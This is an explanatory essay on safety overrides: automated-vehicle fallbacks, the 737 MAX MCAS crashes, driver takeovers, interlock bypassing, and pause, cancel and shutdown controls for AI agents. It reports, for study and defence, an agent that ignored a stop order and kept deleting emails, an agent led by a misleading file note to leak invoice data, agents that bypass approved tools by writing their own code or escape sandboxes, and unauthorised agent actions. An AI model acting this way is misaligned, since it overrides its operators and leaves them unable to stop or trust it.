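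Defenders of fallbacks can reply that the fallback still has an easier job than the main driving software. It doesn't have to overtake, keep to a schedule or find a route across a city. It can slow down, which gives it more time to react, and it runs for only seconds or minutes. Engineers can therefore verify it over a much smaller set of situations, as they do with the simple controller in a Simplex design.

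They can shrink that set further by restricting where the vehicle drives. Brettin and colleagues propose a dedicated system for the minimal risk manoeuvre, and would let the vehicle operate only where this system can perform it. Their example is a car that cannot handle a construction site alone, so a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator cannot stop the car safely, and neither can the driving software, because the site is outside the conditions it was designed for. Under their proposal, the car may enter only if the dedicated system could bring it to an adequate stop from inside the site. Kröger and Brettin suggest a similar limit for roads where every available stop would be too dangerous.

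This reply is convincing for faults that leave the fallback's own sensors and controls intact. It is weaker when the event that triggers the fallback also makes it harder to carry out. Fog, ice, a collision and a city-wide power cut are all reasons to stop, but they also make it harder to find a safe place to stop, so engineers have to test the fallback in those conditions too.

Kröger and Brettin drew up trees of possible events for five of the reasons on their list. In most cases the vehicle could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or operating outside its design conditions. The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants and don't include probabilities, so they can't be used to estimate how often things would go wrong.

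### What the rules require

A United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. A parallel Global Technical Regulation also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

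If a vehicle relies on a person to take over and nobody responds, the UN rules require it to reach a "mitigated risk condition" by itself, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT. Connected Automated Driving (2026) reported that the draft adopted in January required automated driving to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as good as "a competent and careful human driver". A careful driver would avoid stopping on a level crossing, so this general standard could apply to a badly chosen stop even without a specific rule against it.

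The rules specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should get there or where it should end up. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for the vehicle to be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Its examples include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space. Manufacturers must justify their choices in a safety case and monitor their vehicles in use. The rules rely more on these requirements than on pass-or-fail tests.

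Monitoring may miss some of the most useful cases. In a comment on the draft, SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out that manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way.

National and regional rules deal more with what happens after a vehicle reaches its minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin explain that under EU rules from 2022, a fully automated vehicle may leave this condition only after its own checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1, an international standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, is stricter because it always requires human involvement. In Germany, a remote supervisor checks the manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes and can suggest another if the vehicle requests one. In Switzerland, only a driver at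 the scene may move a vehicle that cannot leave by itself. At the federal level, the United States relies on voluntary safety reports from manufacturers.

Kröger and Brettin found no detailed European rules for removing a vehicle whose fault remains. European rules also don't specify whether a vehicle that has lost one of its two power supplies may keep driving with limits or must wait for a tow truck.

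## Human override and its limits

When automation fails or reaches its limits, the last safeguard is often a person who takes control. That person has to notice the problem, understand which part of the automation is causing it, have time to act, and be able to control the machine afterwards. Someone pressing a mixer's stop button has to meet few of these conditions, because nobody has to run the mixer by hand afterwards, but a pilot taking over an aircraft has to meet all four. In 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 found the right switches in less than a minute but still could not save the plane.

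### MCAS and its single sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. According to the FAA's review of the aircraft (2022), these engines would make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow as the aircraft approaches a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS works only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up.

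Pilots also move the stabiliser themselves, using an electric switch on the control column. They call this trimming, and they do it until the aircraft holds its attitude without a steady push or pull on the column.

The original MCAS acted on the signal from one angle-of-attack sensor, even though the aircraft had two. If the signal stayed falsely high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after the pilot had trimmed and released the switch. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of its current position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the column alone.

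A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after a wrongly calibrated sensor triggered MCAS. Few pilots at the time could have understood what was happening, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual, as Shneiderman notes. An alert meant to show disagreement between the two sensors worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. After the crash, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots instructions on unwanted stabiliser movement but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

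### Why the Ethiopian Airlines crew could not trim by hand

Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The times below come from the cockpit transcript in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) and from the summary and comments in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* by BEA, the French agency that assisted the investigation.

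| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:38:43 | The left sensor fails just after take-off, and a stall warning starts to shake the captain's column |
| 05:39:45 | The crew raises the flaps, and MCAS soon moves the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again; the captain trims the nose up for nine seconds |
| 05:40:35 | The first officer suggests the cut-out switches, and the captain agrees |
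| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, but the stabiliser does not move |
| 05:41:47 | The first officer reports that the trim is not working, tries the hand wheel and says that it isn't working either |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS acts again and moves the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1 |
| 05:43:44 | The recorders stop |

The crew knew within seconds that something was wrong, but finding the cause was harder because the failed sensor also distorted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings and kept the automatic throttle at take-off thrust. The captain tried several times to engage the autopilot, which also relied on the false data.

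The cut-out switches stopped MCAS, as the third command shows, by disconnecting all electric trim, including the pilots' own switches. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* notes that this left the crew with only the hand-operated trim wheel. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that on the previous generation of 737s, one of the two switches had cut off only the automatic commands.

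The stabiliser was still far out of position when the crew disconnected it. The captain's long trim input had cancelled the second MCAS command but not the first, so he was pulling the column with 80 pounds of force (about 36 kg) to hold the nose up. Pulling the column raises the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser, which increases the air load on the mechanism that the wheel has to turn. Higher speed also increases this load.

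The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-8 (MAX) Registered ET-AVJ* (2020) gives measurements of the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel. On a test rig with the aircraft in trim, turning the wheel took 15 pounds of force at 250 knots and 21 pounds at 340 knots. At 340 knots and 1.5 units out of trim, it took 30 to 40 pounds, and nobody could turn the wheel with one hand. The accident aircraft was 2.5 units out of trim, which the rig could not reproduce. In a training simulator with the stabiliser at 2.5 units, close to its position in the accident, pilots could barely move the wheel at 220 knots and could not move it at all at 250 or 300 knots.

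Each unit takes about 15 turns, so the crew needed roughly 40 turns of a wheel they could not move. Slowing down would have made the wheel easier to turn, but the thrust stayed at its take-off setting and the speed rose past the aircraft's limit of 340 knots. Briefly letting go of the column would also have reduced the load, but the nose would have dropped, and the aircraft had been only about 1,400 feet above airport level when the crew used the switches.

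The crew must later have turned the electric trim back on. The recorder registers the pilots' electric trim commands only when both switches are in the normal position, and it registered some near the end. MCAS acted five seconds after the last command.

The investigators disagreed about how much the crew contributed. The Ethiopian bureau named only MCAS as the probable cause. BEA agreed about MCAS but argued that the crew should have reduced thrust, used more electric trim and followed the checklists for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed. It added that the first officer, who had 300 flying hours, seemed overwhelmed. The US National Transportation Safety Board also believed that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures.

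A better response may well have saved the aircraft. If the crew had trimmed fully before using the switches, they would hardly have needed the wheel. But the override depended on the crew doing several things in the right order within a minute, while warnings sounded and one pilot pulled with both arms. A designer should not count on every crew to manage that.

### Limits on the new MCAS

The FAA reached a similar conclusion. It required that after any foreseeable stabiliser failure, safety must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The changes appear in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020):

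- MCAS needs signals from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew.
- It can act only once each time the angle becomes too high. Trimming no longer resets it.
- It cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilots lose control of the nose using the column alone.
- The two flight control computers check each other and stop faulty stabiliser commands.

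Like the two-out-of-two voting described earlier, requiring two sensors to agree makes MCAS less likely to act when it should. Some commenters on the FAA's proposal, including families of the victims, objected to this lack of redundancy, and others wanted MCAS removed. The FAA replied that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS, so the function may switch off after a single failure. This is a sound argument for accepting two sensors, though a function the aircraft could not do without would need a third.

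The limit on stabiliser movement is probably the most important change for the crew. Even if both sensors fail in the same way, the pilots can keep control without finding a switch or turning the wheel. The FAA had Boeing test the wheel, and the results met the rules up to the maximum operating speed. The accident aircraft was flying faster than that, so the tests don't show that a crew could have turned the wheel in the same situation.

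### How long drivers take to resume control

Automated cars can also need a person to take over. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the driver reads or plays a game. An alarm then sounds, for instance because a broken-down vehicle is blocking the lane, and researchers time how long the driver takes to brake or steer.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). Average takeover times ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds across experiments, with an overall mean of 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at another task, and less time if the situation was urgent or the alarm used sound or vibration. They were also faster if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. On a real road, a driver may go months without having to take over, so these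 averages could be optimistic.

Takeover times vary more when there is no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over on a motorway at their own pace, which took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A designer who allowed only the average time would leave many drivers too little.

Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers taking over from automation needed about 35 to 40 seconds before their steering became stable. At 30 m/s, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. A driver may have both hands on the wheel after three seconds without knowing whether there is a car in the next lane, yet this would count as a fast takeover if the time were measured only to the first touch of the wheel.

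Under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins to stop by itself. Most drivers can take the wheel in that time, but some need longer to regain full control. The car should therefore request a takeover well before it needs one and keep its emergency braking active afterwards.

### Bainbridge's ironies

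The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such handovers are difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. These tend to be the hardest, and they arise when something has already gone wrong.

The person is then poorly prepared. Skills fade without practice, so a once-expert operator may be clumsy after years of watching a machine do the work. The operator also lacks the feel for the process that someone controlling it by hand would have built up over the previous minutes. Asking operators to watch more closely does little to help, because people cannot concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. If a computer makes decisions too quickly or in too complex a way for a person to check, that person can judge only whether the results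 look acceptable. Anyone legally responsible for overseeing an AI system faces the same difficulty.

The 737's trim wheel fits her argument. An electric motor normally adjusts the trim, so pilots need the wheel mainly after a failure, when it can also be hardest to turn.

Some skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised them. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The study was small, and its pilots were experienced. People who learned their job after it was automated may never have had the skills.

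Bainbridge recommended regular manual control and simulator practice, but simulators can reproduce only the failures that somebody has thought of. Her final irony is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice. Automation can still make a system safer overall. If it prevents a hundred accidents and poor handovers cause five, removing it would be a mistake, but designers should not assume that an operator will prevent those five.

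### When workers bypass the safeguards

People also disable the interlocks that protect them. In a survey published in 2006 by the federation of German accident insurers, workplace safety specialists estimated that workers bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. They linked roughly a quarter of the accidents on such machines to this practice. Even as estimates, these figures are too high to blame on a few reckless workers.

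Workers usually bypassed safeguards because the safeguards got in the way. Setting up a machine, clearing a jam or watching a tool cut can be slow or impossible with the guard shut. If a guard adds 20 seconds to a task that a worker does 60 times a shift, bypassing it saves 20 minutes a day, while an accident may never happen.

Hidden switches and coded tags make bypassing harder, but they don't remove the worker's reason to try. Under ISO's interlock standard, designers therefore go through each task and ask what a worker would gain by defeating the guard. They can then remove the incentive, for example by adding a window so the worker can see the cut or a faster lock to shorten the wait. For setup, the machine can have a mode in which it runs slowly with the guard open, but only while the worker holds down a switch. Pilots who turned off ground warnings because of false alarms had a similar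 motive to workers who bypass guards.

### Alternatives to a single switch

A switch that turns off all the automation at once leaves the operator with a lot to handle. Designers can divide control between the operator and the automation in other ways.

A doctor can cap the total dose from a painkiller pump before the patient receives any. Shneiderman describes a more advanced pump that would use sensors and machine learning to choose doses within such limits, while staff in a control centre watched hundreds of pumps. The doctor can set the limit calmly, with time to consult colleagues, and nobody has to react within seconds. But a limit set in advance can't take account of events nobody foresaw.

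In 1978 the engineers Sheridan and Verplank published a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 5, the computer acts only if a person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person objects within a set time, so it goes ahead even if nobody responds. A timed veto like this is suitable if waiting is more dangerous than acting, as when a cooling system proposes to start a second pump. Approval is safer if a wrong action could do irreversible harm, although the next section shows that approval steps for AI agents have their own problems. The length of the veto period also matters. An operator who spends 10 seconds checking each of 200 proposals needs 33 minutes to get through them, and may soon stop reading.

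**Partial disengagement.** A driver can switch off lane keeping and leave emergency braking on. If the Ethiopian Airlines crew had been able to cut off MCAS but keep their own electric trim, they would not have needed to turn the trim wheel by hand. Separate switches help only if people know which function is failing, and a cockpit with a switch for every function would make that harder to work out. A good compromise is one control that stops every automatic command but leaves the powered controls available to the pilot.

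Shneiderman objects to the Sheridan–Verplank scale, and to the six levels commonly used for self-driving cars, because both imply that more automation must mean less human control. He treats automation and control as separate dimensions and thinks designers should usually aim for a high level of both. A bicycle has high human control and little automation, while a land mine has little of either. A phone camera has a high level of both. It sets the focus and exposure and steadies the picture, but the user chooses what to photograph, sees the result beforehand and can tap the screen to correct the focus.

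He also warns against excessive automation, citing the original MCAS, and against excessive human control, which he says exists when a drunk driver can start a car or a train driver can take a curve too fast.

The framework works well when the person and the computer control different things. A lift passenger chooses the floor and the computer controls the motor, so their commands don't conflict. The trade-off returns when both control the same part at the same time. The captain of flight 302 was trimming the stabiliser nose up while MCAS was trimming it nose down. The designer still has to decide which command prevails in such a conflict and by how much. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers have yet to develop objective measures of control and autonomy, so it is also difficult to test whether a design scores highly on both.

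### Functions too fast to override

Some functions leave no time for a person to intervene. An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, before the driver can react, so it cannot wait for approval or allow a veto. Anti-lock brakes and pacemakers also act too quickly for anyone to supervise each action. Shneiderman accepts high automation and low human control for such devices, provided that developers design them with extreme care, test them extensively and monitor them in use.

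An override can make a fast-acting safety function more dangerous, as the Auto GCAS test team found when pilots interfered with an automatic pull-up. If the automation is right much more often than a startled person, letting that person interrupt it will cause more deaths than it prevents.

This argument requires evidence that the automation is more reliable, including when its sensors fail. The designers of the original MCAS were also very confident in their system, but its task did not require it to act repeatedly within seconds on data from one sensor. Even with an airbag, people can have control before and after a crash. They can switch off the passenger airbag before fitting a rear-facing child seat, and engineers can study crash records and recall a faulty design.

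## Pausing and cancelling the actions of an AI agent

An AI agent can send an email or a payment before anyone has time to object, so operators often want it to stop and ask first. An agent consists of a language model and software that lets the model call tools, such as a database search or a bank's payment system. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system that is given a task in ordinary language and whose model decides along the way which steps to take, in what order and how many. The same agent may do the same task differently each time, so nobody can check all its possible behaviour in advance.

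A stop control for an AI agent has to work on the software that carries out the model's requests, because telling the model to stop does not work reliably. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

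### Four guarantees

AI agents often carry out several actions at once to save time. Suppose an agent is looking up an order, emailing a supplier and preparing a payment when its operator presses "pause". The pause might hold all three actions or only the payment, or it might let all three finish and block new ones.

A stop command may also fail to arrive. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026), a draft for the internet's main standards body, treats deciding to stop, sending the command, receiving it, applying it and observing the result as separate facts, so evidence of one does not prove the next. If the agent runs on three servers, a confirmation from one does not show that the other two have stopped.

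Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint by an independent researcher in London, sets out four guarantees that operators expect:

1. **Pause.** None of the actions under the operator's control takes effect while the agent waits for a decision.
2. **Rejection.** A rejected action never takes effect.
3. **Resumption.** Each action takes effect at most once, even if the software repeats a step after a pause.
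4. **Cancellation and timeout.** Once the software reports that the agent has stopped, no further action takes effect.

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when an email tool hands over a message for delivery. The agent may keep calculating during a pause, as long as nothing it does reaches the outside world.

### Tests of six frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, which is ready-made software for calling tools, pausing and cancelling. Khan tested LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests were small programs in which fixed steps replaced the language model's choices. Each action added a line to a log when it took effect, so Khan could see whether it had happened during a pause and how many times.

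Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped its own branch of the work, but an action on a parallel branch took effect before anyone could decide. CrewAI takes comments only after a tool has run, so it had no such pause to test.

A faster reviewer would not help, because the parallel action finished within the step that started the pause. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows. Pausing did not stop any of the 577 actions running in parallel in the same step. It held back all 331 parallel actions due in later steps and all 363 actions that came after the approval on the same branch.

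Results on the other guarantees were mixed. Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action after a pause, while the LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks kept a record of finished work and did not repeat it. In all six, at least one kind of action could take effect after a cancellation. OpenAI's framework rejects a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, which is better than accepting a limit it cannot enforce.

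Defenders of the frameworks could object that the parallel action had no approval step of its own, and that developers should add one to every action that needs it. Khan replies that LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow stops, and calls the problem a mismatch with what operators are led to expect, not necessarily a bug. The objection is reasonable, but an operator who sees "paused" may still wrongly assume that nothing is happening.

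Khan then connected four language models to LangGraph and ran each 300 times. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. This happened every time a model requested a consequential action together with a harmless one, such as a lookup, and was almost inevitable because the test program put the approval and the consequential action on parallel branches. The total therefore mainly measures how often the models combined such requests, on three tasks that Khan used because they tend to produce these combinations.

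The problem is probably much rarer in ordinary use. On a customer-service benchmark that Khan did not write, two models made 71 sets of requests that included a consequential action, and none also included a harmless lookup. Claude always requested consequential actions one at a time, while GPT-4o combined two or more in 9 of its 52 sets. Khan collected 13 public reports of failed stop controls, but none described an action taking effect on a parallel branch while someone was deciding.

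However, although models tend to request actions one at a time, nothing requires them to. When Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that each needed two independent consequential actions, such as releasing software and announcing it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. Newer models may behave differently, and the frameworks may have changed since Khan tested them.

### A gate outside the framework

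When an approval and another action run in parallel, a framework can make the action wait its turn, let it through, or check it at the point where it would take effect. The first option gives up the speed of parallel work. Khan's repair, SoundGate, uses the third. It is a separate program that every tool must ask before acting. Each request identifies the agent's current run and the action, for example "pay invoice 1042". The gate then applies these rules in order:

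1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action in this run, refuse.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

Because cancellation comes first, a late approval cannot release a payment from a cancelled run. The second rule prevents double payments only if the action keeps the same name when the framework repeats a step. If the software generated a new name for each attempt, the gate would treat the repeat as a new payment. If it used only the supplier's name, the gate would block that supplier's second invoice.

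With the gate in place, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. Khan also tested whether the gate blocked legitimate work. In 20 customer-service sessions, it released all 20 consequential actions, typically delaying them by about a thousandth of a second. If the gate fails, the tools must not act, just as the mixer's motor stops when its relay loses power.

Like the trusted parts around unverified software in an aircraft, the gate is small enough to verify even though the language model is not. Khan proved that a mathematical description of the gate's logic obeys its safety rules for any number of runs and actions. A comparison of this description with the real program over 12 million random operations found no differences. By the method used earlier for clean test records, this result gives 95% confidence that the two would differ on fewer than one in 4 million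 similar operations, but it does not prove that the program is correct. The work also found two faults that earlier tests had missed, including one that could release the same action twice.

The repair depends on complete mediation, which means every action with outside effects passes through the same gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, that tool can act without permission. Kaptein and colleagues add that an agent able to write code could bypass the approved email tool by writing its own.

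Khan proposes that the operating system block every network connection from the tools except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then produces an error the first time somebody uses it, instead of acting unchecked. Network rules do not cover files or memory that the tools share with other programs, so these need their own restrictions.

### An agent that pays invoices

Holding every action for approval would make an agent almost useless, so the safeguard should depend on how easily people can undo the action. For example, a company's agent might read invoices, update the accounts and pay suppliers, and some of these actions are harder to undo than others.

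| Action | Can the company undo it? | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a list of payments | Yes, by deleting the draft | None |
| Mark an invoice as checked | Yes, by restoring the old entry | A log of every change and an undo command |
| Pay a supplier | Only if the bank or the supplier cooperates | Approval of the exact amount and recipient, and a cap |

Suppose each review costs £5 of staff time and reviewers catch 60% of mistakes. If a wrong payment loses £2,000 and p is the probability that a payment is wrong, a review prevents an average loss of 0.6 × £2,000 × p, or £1,200p. The review is worth its cost if p is above 5/1,200, or 1 in 240. If a wrong entry in the accounts costs £10 to correct, a review saves an average of only £6p, so reviews are worthwhile only if more than 83% of the entries are wrong.

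The cap limits the loss when a reviewer misses a mistake. A limit of £2,000 per payment would still allow ten payments of £1,900, so the company also needs a daily limit, much as a pain pump caps the total dose. If the daily limit is £10,000 and the agent has already paid £9,000, two £1,000 payments made at the same time could each pass the check but together exceed the limit. The gate therefore has to check and count each payment before checking the next.

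Some actions are harder to undo than they look. If the agent changes a supplier's bank details, the company can easily restore the old ones, but it cannot easily recover money the agent has already sent to the new account. Changing bank details should therefore also need approval.

If nobody answers an approval request, the payment should stay on hold or expire as rejected. The timed veto described earlier would be a bad choice because the payment would go through whenever the reviewer didn't respond in time.

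Now suppose the operator cancels the run at 10:05, while the agent has several actions under way.

| Situation at 10:05 | Effect of cancelling | What staff still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A payment is waiting for approval | The gate drops it | Pay the invoice another way if it is genuine |
| A background program is still preparing a payment | The program may continue, but the gate refuses the payment | Nothing |
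| The gate has released a payment, but the bank has not confirmed it | None | Find out whether it went through, and try to recall it |
| The agent has changed an entry in the accounts | None | Restore the old entry from the log |
| The agent has emailed a supplier | None | Send a correction |

A card payment may have two stages, first reserving the money and then collecting it. If the operator rejects the second stage, the reservation remains until somebody cancels it. Khan's gate can control each stage, but it cannot reverse the first if the second fails.

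### Rules for single actions and for sequences

A payment cap needs only a running total, but other limits depend on what the agent did earlier. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and then sends an email outside the company. Either action may be acceptable by itself, but together they could leak the data. Ordinary access control can block either action, but usually cannot block only the combination.

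*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with invoices. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A misleading note in the files causes the agent to copy the full invoice details into a report, which it then asks to send. The email tool is permitted and the auditor is an approved recipient, so a rule that checks only the final action allows the email.

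The monitor records which files the agent used to make each new file. When the agent tries to send the report, the monitor traces the report's contents back to the invoice details and compares the result with the user's instruction. It then allows the action, reports a violation, or reports that there is not enough evidence to decide.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor as a gate with two small language models. Each model did 120 runs designed to lead it into a forbidden action. With the gate, the number of runs in which the model carried out such an action fell from 52 to 6 for the first model and from 58 to 7 for the second. The number of legitimate tasks completed, also out of 120 each, fell from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106.

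The monitor's record of the agent's earlier steps accounted for most of the difference. In a separate test of 80 violations that depended on those steps, the full monitor detected 69, but only 16 without the record. When the record was incomplete, it detected 51, and the agent completed only 77% of its legitimate tasks because the gate also blocked actions it could not evaluate.

Rules for sequences are therefore more powerful than rules for single actions, but they need a larger trusted component that monitors everything the agent does. When several agents work together, the monitor may need records from all of them. In another of Kaptein and colleagues' examples, a bank's advisory agent reads details of a secret deal and then gives work to a trading agent. Neither agent breaks a rule that applies to it alone, but the exchange may pass information across a barrier between their departments.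 The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

A company can combine the two kinds of rule. Simple limits on single actions, such as the payment cap, still work when the history is incomplete, and rules for sequences can cover the combinations that those limits miss.

### How carefully people review approvals

Even a perfect gate releases a bad payment if the reviewer approves it. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. People who had to decide on every action still approved 40% of those seven, so they caught about 60%, the figure used in the invoice example.

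Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. For instance, 88% of this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but fairly harmless. More worryingly, 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. The simulation used no real accounts, so people may have been less careful than they would be with their own files and money.

Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the group that decided every time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the agent then asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved two-thirds of them. Rules set in advance save effort and protect people firmly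 only if people are willing to choose "never".

Giving people more information can help them reject unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. With an ordinary prompt that briefly described the next action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With the original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%, but the typical decision took 39 seconds instead of 16. A third design presented the same facts as the log and added a sentence explaining what the action would do, given the earlier steps. With this design, they approved 24%, although the difference from the log could be due to chance.

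Real reviewers may do worse, because most of the requests they see are harmless. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping reviews when they were in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a setup program may look routine, but approving it lets any code in the program run.

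Like the factory workers who bypass slow guards, these users have a practical reason to remove the safeguard. Fewer prompts, limited to actions that are hard to undo, give them less reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the prompt should also show whether the user can reverse the action. Hossain and colleagues would let the gate block clear violations by itself and send people the cases it cannot judge, with a note of what evidence is missing.

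## Shutting down a whole AI system

A gate can stop one agent from paying one invoice. If the model behind the agent turns out to be dangerous, its developer may have to stop every copy at once, including those doing useful work for other companies. The command then has to reach thousands of computers, and several people may claim the right to give or refuse it. The system may also behave differently because somebody can switch it off, which would violate the last of the six conditions for a simple interlock.

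### How far a stop command reaches

A large AI service runs copies of one model on many servers. Each copy needs the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Running the model to answer a request is called inference. The most direct way to shut down the system is to halt inference on every server.

Suppose a developer sends a stop command to 5,000 servers, and each has a 99.9% chance of receiving and obeying it. On average, five servers will keep running, and the chance that all 5,000 stop is under 1%. Repeating the command helps with servers that missed it by chance, but not with a server that someone left off the list. Requiring signed permission to run, as described earlier for remote machines, works better although it causes more false stops, because a server missing from the list gets no permission and stops.

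Programs started by an AI system's agents can keep running after the model is stopped. An agent may have launched a program on another company's server, for example, or scheduled a task to run every night. These programs rely on credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems, so operators have to cancel the credentials too. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire after a set time. With one-hour credentials, a forgotten program loses access within an hour unless it can renew them itself. Sherlock would also give each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it. If they share an identity, cancelling it also locks out the employee, and staff may hesitate to do that on suspicion alone.

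Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC advises organisations to always run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that controls what they can communicate with, and to be able to "pull the plug" immediately if somebody detects or reports an incident, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. Organisations should also make it easy for outsiders to identify an agent's operator. The first people to notice a runaway agent may work for the company it is attacking, and they can't ask the operator to stop it if they don't know who that is.

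A sandbox helps staff stop an agent as well as contain it, because they can cut the sandbox's network connection from outside without the agent's cooperation. It does not help once the agent has escaped.

Copies outside the developer's control are the hardest to stop. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out that AI also runs on phones and laptops, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, quoted by IT Brew, compares the idea to shutting down the internet globally.

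These objections rule out a universal switch for AI. They are much weaker against a switch for one model whose weights have never left its developer's data centres, since the developer knows where every copy is. To keep the switch useful, the developer has to prevent anyone from stealing or copying the weights.

### Services that depend on the model

Switching off a mixer is safe, but shutting down a model that thousands of companies use may not be. If a hospital uses the model to tidy up letters, a shutdown would slow down its letters, but it could delay an ambulance if the hospital also uses the model to decide which emergency calls to answer first. The developer may not know that the hospital uses the model for emergency calls.

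Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt such work overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models, so a single stop could affect many of them at once, like a common-cause failure. Both recommend that companies list where they use AI, note which provider each use relies on, and have a fallback for the most important uses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports similar advice from the NCSC, which also asks for response plans that cover a loss of control.

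An earlier version of the same model is the most convenient fallback, but it may have the fault that led to the shutdown, because developers often reuse training data and methods. A different company's model is less likely to have the same fault. Handing the work back to people becomes riskier the longer a service has run well, because their skills fade, as Bainbridge described.

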